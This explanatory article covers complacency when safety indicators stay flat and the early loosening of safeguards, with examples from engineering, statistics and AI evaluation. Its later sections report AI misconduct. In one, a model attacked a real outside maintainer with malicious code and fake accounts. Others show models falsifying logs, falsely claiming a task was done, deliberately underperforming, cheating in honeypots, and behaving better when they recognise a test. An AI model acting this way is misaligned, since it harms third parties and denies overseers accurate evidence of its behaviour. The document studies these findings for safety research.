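# Complacency from stable safety indicators and the early relaxation of safety thresholds in AI

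## How quiet results can lead to weaker safeguards

Complacency from stable safety indicators occurs when an organisation takes a long run of good safety results as proof that a system is safe enough, and then weakens its safeguards or fails to update them as the system changes. Engineers and sociologists have described it in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. Researchers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence, where companies use test scores and incident counts to help decide whether to release a system and how closely to supervise it.

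Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can issue refunds of up to $50 by itself. Staff must approve anything larger, and they also read one reply in ten before it goes out. In its first weeks the agent kept giving wrong delivery dates, and customers complained daily. The company fixed that, and for the past year about six customers a month have complained, out of 20,000 conversations.

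The complaint count is a *safety indicator*, a measure the company takes as a sign of how safe the agent is. The *underlying risk* is the actual chance and size of harm, whether or not any indicator shows it. The year in which the count stayed at six is a *plateau*, a period when the indicator has stopped moving. The 20,000 conversations are the agent's *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could occur. Complaints are a *lagging indicator* because they count harm that has already happened. A *leading indicator* measures conditions that make harm more likely, such as the share of replies that staff have to correct before sending.

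A safety indicator can quite easily fail to reflect the actual risk. When a customer of the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap queried a price change, the company's AI agent confirmed as fact a typing error that halved the number of rolls in the subscription, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company shut the agent down once it learned of the mistake. A University of Sydney article (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot described a policy that did not exist, and the customer sued and won. In both cases somebody noticed the error and objected. A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so the retailer with six complaints a month could also have any number of errors that nobody has noticed.

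A safety indicator can also change because people become more or less willing to report incidents. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe how reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported them immunity from prosecution, then fell six-fold after it withdrew the immunity. Near-collisions are *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. The actual number of near-collisions is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the legal rule.

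### The loop

The process runs in five steps, which the retailer could go through without anyone behaving badly.

1. Safeguards, luck or both keep visible harm low. Staff catch some bad replies before customers see them, and no fraudster has yet tried the refund tool.
2. The indicator flattens at about six complaints a month.
3. Managers take the flat reading as proof that the safeguards are adequate, or more than adequate.
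4. They loosen the safeguards, or leave them as they are while the agent gains new abilities and handles more conversations.
5. The underlying risk rises before the indicator does, so the next few months of sixes seem to confirm the decision.

Marais and Leveson describe how this happens in industry. A high accident rate leads to close oversight, which reduces accidents until people stop believing that one can happen. Oversight then looks "draconian and unnecessarily costly", and under budget pressure the organisation cuts training, certification and inspection. Inertia in the system keeps the accident rate low for a while, so the reduced oversight looks justified, and when accidents do begin, few people connect them with cuts made long before. Their example is NASA, which built one of the best safety programmes of its time after the Apollo launch-pad fire of 1967. Nearly two decades later,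 the commission on the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* found that the agency had cut back several safety organisations, apparently because managers thought that "routine" flights would need less of their work.

A glossary titled *Safety Culture*, drawing on the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, defines safety as "a dynamic non-event", meaning a stable outcome that people produce by constant adjustment. On that definition, a stable safety indicator may result from the effort that managers are thinking of cutting, so it is weak evidence that the effort is unnecessary. The effort is also hard to defend in a budget meeting. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on patient safety, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) point out that if safety means the absence of accidents, perfect safety leaves nothing to measure, and the people responsible for it struggle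 to show that their work achieves anything.

Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, turned a similar account into a computer simulation of an operator, such as a chemical plant or an airline, and its regulator. The supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, sets out the equations, and two of them carry most of the argument. In the first, perceived risk *R* moves towards a level set by the frequency of common failures, *F*:

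rate of change of *R* = (*aF* − *R*) / *T*

Here *a* converts failures into perceived risk and *T* is the time people take to change their minds. Only a disaster or a whistleblower can push *R* up by another route. As common failures become rarer, *R* falls, the regulator trusts the operator more, and the two agree to run down the capacity that would contain a serious event. The second equation decides whether a disaster occurs:

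*D* = max(0, *L* − *C*) × *k*

*L* is the likelihood of a disastrous event, *C* is the remaining capacity to prevent one, and *k* sets the scale of the damage. The disaster term *D* is zero while *C* exceeds *L*, so it stays at zero even if the margin between them shrinks from ten units to one. People in the model are therefore watching *F*, which improves through ordinary learning, even though the danger depends on *L* and *C*.

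A simulation like this shows that the loop can lead from ordinary behaviour to disaster, but not how often that happens. It also makes clear which failures a quiet year gives evidence about. At the retailer, complaints fell because the company fixed errors in delivery dates, which were frequent and easy to see. That drop is not evidence about whether a stranger could talk the agent into revealing another customer's address.

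In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model passes its tests and then runs without incident, the companies building the most advanced AI treat the result as validating both the model and the tests, and that each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next one. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) raised a narrower worry about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness while it had caused no headline-grabbing economic harm. Both titles use "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a departure from a safety norm becomes normal after it repeatedly causes no disaster.

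### Accepting, lowering and outgrowing

The retailer's $50 limit is a simple *safety threshold*, a stated level of capability or risk at which an organisation must apply stronger safeguards or stop. AI labs publish thresholds for much more serious dangers in policies called *safety frameworks*, and apply them at *release gates*, decision points that a model may pass only if it meets stated safety conditions. When an indicator stops changing, three things can happen to a threshold, and people often call all of them complacency.

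The company may accept the plateau, keeping the $50 limit and the one-in-ten check but no longer trying to get below six complaints a month. That can be a sensible use of money if the agent and its workload stay the same. But if use grows, accepting the same complaint rate means accepting more complaints. At 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would produce 30 unhappy customers instead of six. Hollnagel and colleagues make this point about hospitals, where the rate of harm seems stable but treatment injures more patients as demand rises.

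Or the company may lower the threshold by letting the agent refund up to $500 without approval. Somebody has to make that decision, and it usually leaves a record. A company can also lower a threshold less visibly. Marais and Leveson mention the safety deadline that is repeatedly postponed, which lowers the goal without changing its wording.

The third possibility is that the company keeps the same threshold while the system gains abilities that the threshold doesn't cover. Suppose the $50 limit stays, but over the year the retailer lets the agent change delivery addresses and reissue lost orders. A thief who couldn't have obtained a $500 refund can now redirect a $500 parcel. The confidence-trap model includes this as a separate feedback loop, in which the industry revises its standards less and less as failures become rare, while new uses, components and materials make those standards less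 relevant. This is probably the hardest of the three to catch, since nobody decides to relax the threshold and an auditor would find full compliance. It matters particularly for AI because developers can give a deployed agent a better model or new tools in an afternoon.

### Inattentive people and complacent organisations

Psychologists use "complacency" to describe a person's behavior. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency, lists three conditions that most definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and the lapse leads to a performance failure. Studies find complacency more often when the automation is highly reliable, and they find it in experts as well as novices.

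Programmers who review code written by AI agents may be growing less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who made 11,429 of these reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who were only updating their trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the drop in comments could also reflect better code, which gives reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure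 of whether the code improved.

Less checking can also be a deliberate change of method. Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder show that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. That share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent at about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as users moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described matching their scrutiny of AI agents to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system, though some accounts suggested that people had not noticed at the time how little they were checking.

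An organisation can become complacent in its budgets, staffing and rules even if every employee stays attentive. The retailer's reviewers could carefully read every reply they were given while the company cut the sample from one in ten to one in a hundred. The reverse also happens, when the sample stays at one in ten but reviewers begin to skim and managers still treat human review as a full-strength safeguard. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which might reduce skimming but would not restore a sample that the company has cut.

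### When loosening a safeguard is justified

Safeguards need not last for ever. Common failures become rarer as people learn from them, and a rule written in the first month of a new technology is partly a guess. There are two good reasons to relax a safeguard. The underlying risk may have fallen, for instance because the retailer has cut off the agent's access to payment details and no longer needs a check against leaking them. Or new evidence may show that the company set the rule too strictly in the first place. *Early relaxation* means loosening a safeguard or threshold before the underlying risk has fallen enough to justify it. It does not include correcting a rule that was always stricter than the risk required.

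A year without refund fraud under a $50 limit is very weak evidence that a $500 limit would be safe, because the lower limit may be the reason there was no fraud. The retailer would learn more by hiring someone to try to defraud the agent, or by raising the limit for a small group of customers and checking every refund.

Competitive pressure can also lead people to loosen a safeguard, even when they judge the risk correctly. A manager may know that the agent has become more dangerous and still raise the limit because a rival pays refunds instantly. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China is weakening the standards for military AI in this way. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. They argue that engineers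 can estimate how large a risk is, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it is acceptable. Their argument is about who has the authority to set thresholds, so a company could fail their test without being complacent.

When a company with a good safety record relaxes a rule, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether the reason is complacency, competitive pressure or honest correction. Barkett and colleagues, whose argument is conceptual and rests on an analogy with past disasters, concede that the public signs they point to, such as departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies, fit organisations that are learning as well as organisations that are drifting. As a partial test, they propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which suggests learning, or competitors' moves, which suggests drift. The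 test needs a series of revisions, and it will not settle a case in which a rival's launch and a reassuring study arrive in the same month. The practical question is what else could distinguish a justified change from drift while the safety indicator is still flat, before an accident shows which it was.

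## What a low, flat indicator can and cannot show

A flat indicator cannot settle whether a company is right to loosen a safeguard, but it does carry some information, and the amount is easiest to work out when the reading is zero. Suppose a company puts an AI agent through *n* independent tests and the agent passes them all. If the chance of failing any one test is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is the solution of

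(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: when *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when a journal reports a complication rate of zero or when they have not yet had a disaster of their own.

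Ten thousand clean test runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.03%. At 10 million runs a week, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a week. The tests are also compatible with no failures, so 3,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds, for example to estimate the risk of an accident that requires two safeguards to fail.

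The rule also applies to a year without incidents. The retailer had no refund fraud in 240,000 conversations, but the average could still be as high as three frauds a year at the same volume. Fraud fits the rule badly, however, because the rule assumes independent trials, and a thief who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others. Test prompts can also lack independence. Ten thousand prompts generated from a hundred templates may contain little more information than a hundred prompts. The bound also fails if the grader overlooks bad answers or if the company changes the model after testing it.

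The most serious problem is a test that does not resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use, and that engineers had no method for carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. Suppose the retailer's tests left out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of its real conversations, and the agent mishandles half of those. The true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, about 17 times the supposed upper bound, and passing more of the same tests would only lower the bound further below the true rate.

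### What an incident count leaves out

Once a system is in use, the company usually watches a count of incidents. That count is the product of three things:

detected incidents = exposure × failure rate × share detected

The company sees the product of the three terms and often knows the exposure, but the other two terms can change without anyone noticing. All four rows below give a count of ten.

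| Situation | Runs | Failure rate | True failures | Share detected | Detected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use doubles, detection halves | 40,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Failure rate doubles, detection halves | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Failure rate halves, detection doubles | 20,000 | 0.25% | 50 | 20% | 10 |

In the second and third rows, true failures double from 100 to 200 while the share detected falls from 10% to 5%, so the count stays at 10. In the last row, the system has become safer, but the count does not reflect this because the company has also become better at finding failures.

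Even for something as visible as a car crash, the share detected can be low. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of American driving, against estimated true figures of 382 and 103. Roughly half of crashes and three-quarters of injuries are therefore reported. A driverless fleet that logged every crash would look worse than human drivers on reported crashes even if it were equally safe. For AI models, the share detected can also fall because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

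The complaint count alone doesn't show what share of failures is detected, but a company can estimate that share by also looking for failures in another way. If the retailer's staff reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and found five wrong answers, that would suggest about 100 wrong answers in a month of 20,000 conversations. Six complaints that month would then mean a detection rate of about 6%. The estimate is rough because five is a small number and reviewers also miss errors.

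Small counts are also noisy. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a failure rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 failures. At six complaints a month, the retailer would need 16 months to collect that many. A year of complaints at that rate would establish the average rate only to within about 23%, and a modest upward drift during the year could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

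Even a complete count of incidents would not show how severe they were or what harm is still to come. A wrong delivery date and a customer's address given to a stalker each add one to the total, so ten incidents this month may be far worse than ten last month. A thief may also use a customer's details months after the agent leaked them, much as deaths in an epidemic follow infections by weeks, and until then the month of the leak looks safer than it was.

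### How much testing rare failures need

Better counting would not help much with failures that are both very rare and very harmful. Aviation engineers faced this problem when they began using computers to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a very crude estimate of the rate. Such a strict target is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still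 have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli tested whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers fix it. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.08% after they had removed six. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program at its normal speed.

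Testing can be feasible for systems that receive few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. At ten inputs a second, it is over a million years. A popular AI model is much closer to the second case, since people may send it more requests in an hour than its developer ran in testing.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so programmers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000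 years of running. One would therefore expect a plateau after a period of fixing, when mostly rare faults are left. The plateau does not show how much damage those faults could do.

They also derive what an observer should expect after a period with no failures. For someone who starts with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive a further *t* hours is

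*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but it has to be very strong. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must more or less believe before testing that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

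A developer's good record gives only limited confidence in its next project. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. The formula assumes that each project resembles the last, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably optimistic even for ordinary software. An AI company that treats ten uneventful releases as evidence about an eleventh, more capable model makes the same assumption where it is harder to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, combining the record with a failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the later international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of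 safety-critical software while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet had fatal crashes at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of the study. Injuries and ordinary crashes are more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that their rates are no higher than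 for human drivers.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but most of those miles would come from cars already in ordinary use, so the public would carry the risk while the evidence built up. Likewise, an AI product with 10 million runs a week can get more use within minutes of release than in its developer's whole test programme, but that evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

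### Small incidents as a guide to large ones

When fatal crashes are too rare to measure, the more common minor crashes can seem like a useful guide to them. In industrial safety, that idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle and concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the tip.

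Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, argues that Heinrich's ratio has no sound basis. Nobody has been able to find the original data, and Heinrich's description of it changed without explanation. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, but by the third they were "of the same kind and involving the same person". Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. On Heinrich's figures, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping injury. Many of Heinrich's followers also misread "major injury" as death or maiming, when he meant any injury serious enough to report to an insurer.

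Manuele's better evidence comes from American workers' compensation claims. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. Cost is an imperfect measure of severity, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a triangle that shrinks evenly. BP made a similar mistaken assumption before the 2005 disaster at its Texas City refinery. According to a review panel's statement reported by CBS News, the company took falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refinery processes were acceptably safe.

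There is also good evidence that less serious incidents predict deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that such incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, and each reportable event without injury multiplied them by 1.08. A second paper on American mining data, *Heinrich Revisited*, also supports using the triangle for individual mines, with caveats.

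But large mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other types of incident, the figure for disabling injuries fell from 6.6 to 1.37. Injuries that cost working days, and lesser reportable injuries, no longer predicted deaths. Part of this drop may be an artefact, since a mine's size also affects how many injuries it has, and the researchers caution that controlling for size can hide a real effect. Still, much of the link between raw injury counts and deaths seems to reflect the number of hours worked.

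The events without injury kept a small but statistically significant effect, multiplying the odds by 1.02. This makes sense because the events mines have to report in this category include unplanned roof falls, gas explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which can kill anyone in the way. Manuele makes a similar exception for frequent accidents that involve a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or electrical contact, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. A minor incident is useful as a warning if the same mechanism could have produced a major one. By that test, the retailer's wrong delivery dates are not a useful warning, but a single case in which the agent changed an address for somebody who wasn't the account holder would be, even if it did no harm.

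### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The limits on testing apply when each test yields only a pass or a fail. Tests of language models can provide more information, because a model may give many different answers to the same question and a tester can estimate the probability of each. A question that draws a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always look harmless if the tester asks it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use these small probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict how a model will respond to many more questions than they have tested.

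They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

For the riskiest queries, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that the score should rise in a straight line as the queries become rarer. If *ψ*ₙ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

log(1/*n*) = *aψ*ₙ + *b*

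The researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test set, then put in a larger *n*. They can use 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the remaining queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tried, forecasts for the riskiest query came that close 72% of the time. Some of the misses were large, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 when averaged on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts that are too low are the ones that create false confidence, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

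Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is somewhat artificial. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers repeatedly and checked them for key information. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast whether some set of developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer would most want a forecast, when no instructions in the test set had yet produced the bad choice more than half the time.

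Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. The chance of at least one bad output is one minus the product of each query's chance of a good output. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Measuring elicitation probabilities improves on counting failures and partly answers an objection that Littlewood and Strigini raised in 1993. They argued that engineers can extrapolate for a bridge because stress on it is continuous, whereas software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs with no measurable build-up. The elicitation probability gives testers something continuous to measure. The method still assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test, that nobody adapts their attacks to the model's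 responses, and that the ten riskiest test queries already show the shape of the extreme tail. The experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times the number of test queries, while a popular model may receive billions.

Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic as well, which would reduce the gap between test and use. A company could then see the highest elicitation probability rise while its incident count was still zero, provided the model behaves the same way when the company measures it as it does when customers use it.

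## Why AI safety tests can go quiet while risk remains

A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can have a clean test record. Its measured failure rate may fall over time simply because it has become better at noticing tests.

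### Models that recognise tests

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this awareness in OpenAI's o3 model over a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks, before any safety training. The paper uses alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stage. OpenAI had not trained o3 on any such tests, so the awareness seems to have been a by-product of making the model more capable.

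In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as one reason, according to a post by Ivanov. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use. OpenAI also monitors models during training and deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

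A chain of thought shows only what the model writes down, so Anthropic also uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for unstated awareness of being tested. An investigator reviews each transcript with these tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results showing that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully, or it might take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

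*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect using a *honeypot*, a test that deliberately gives the model a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single honeypot, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

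Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's sentence had such a large effect, since it mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the objective. The share of tests a model recognises is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate its results are.

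### A falling attack rate with two explanations

The clearest example of the difficulty comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that during the institute's cybersecurity exercises in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real, uninvolved software maintainer. The model submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. No one was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

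Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, using a summary of its earlier work and a simulator in place of the internet. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked separately, that an attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack every time, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in the replay.

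They also built 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
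| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 may have happened because Anthropic trained the later models to respect limits better, or because they are better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Anthropic's more recent models did both much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)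 reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. The models' stated reasons do not help much, because a model that has recognised an alignment test might well write that attacking is out of scope.

The numbers could also be too high, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% may be an overestimate. But models can be wrong about this, so the belief is no reason to dismiss what they do. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated character, and OpenAI has found models voicing the same kind of belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

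To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the models' awareness while keeping the task the same, for example by running Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 through the same scenarios twice, once with awareness raised and once with it lowered. If better training explains the improvement, Opus 5.5 should still hardly ever attack when its awareness is low. If awareness explains it, Opus 5.5's attack rate should climb towards 60% in that condition, and Mythos 5's rate should drop when it knows what the test is for. A result in between would show roughly how much each cause contributes.

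Researchers can easily make a model more aware that it is being tested, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that they should state the objective and not merely mention a test. Making a model less aware is harder. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal features linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also miss real warning signs, so the experiment would need a control in which researchers suppress unrelated features equally strongly. Selecting only the runs in which a model never mentions a test wouldn't be enough, because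 the model may have recognised the test without writing that it had.

### Training that improves only some behaviour

Training can improve a model's behaviour in one test and leave related behaviour much as it was. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests pressures an agent to falsify a log after it has recorded values above a permitted limit. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Reasoning about graders and hidden oversight also fell, from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%. The model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or to stop writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

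Other tests gave much less encouraging results over the same period, so a company that watched only the log test would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. In one, o3 faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. It reasoned about graders and oversight in 58.3% of runs at release, down only slightly from 62.1% before. In another, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its developer from deploying it. It deliberately underperformed 10.8% of the time, up from 1.7%.

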